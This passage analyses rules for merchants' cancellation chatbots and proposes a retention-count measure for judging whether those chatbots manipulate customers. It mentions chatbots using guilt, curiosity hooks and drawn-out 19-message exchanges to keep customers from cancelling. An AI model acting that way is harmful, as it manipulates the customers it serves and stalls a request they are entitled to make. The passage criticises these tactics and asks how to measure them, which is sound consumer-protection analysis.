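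That argument is a strong reason not to treat the rules as sufficient, but a weaker reason not to have them, because a chatbot without rules can use guilt and also take 19 messages. The rules would do net harm only if the tactics they push merchants towards hurt customers more than the ones they remove. The curiosity hook makes that possible, but existing studies don't compare chatbots tuned with and without such rules. Until someone tests this, it is sensible to enforce the three rules without accepting compliance as a defence against a broader charge of manipulation.

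A merchant could also report how many customers who asked to cancel are still paying a month later, a measure that doesn't depend on wording. Suppose that out of every 1,000 such customers, 30 are still paying after using a plain chatbot that cancels on request, and 110 after using the merchant's usual chatbot. Something in the usual chatbot's conversations kept the additional 80. It may have been a good discount, which would be fair, or manipulation. The count can't distinguish the two, so someone would have to ask the customers who stayed whether they are glad they did.
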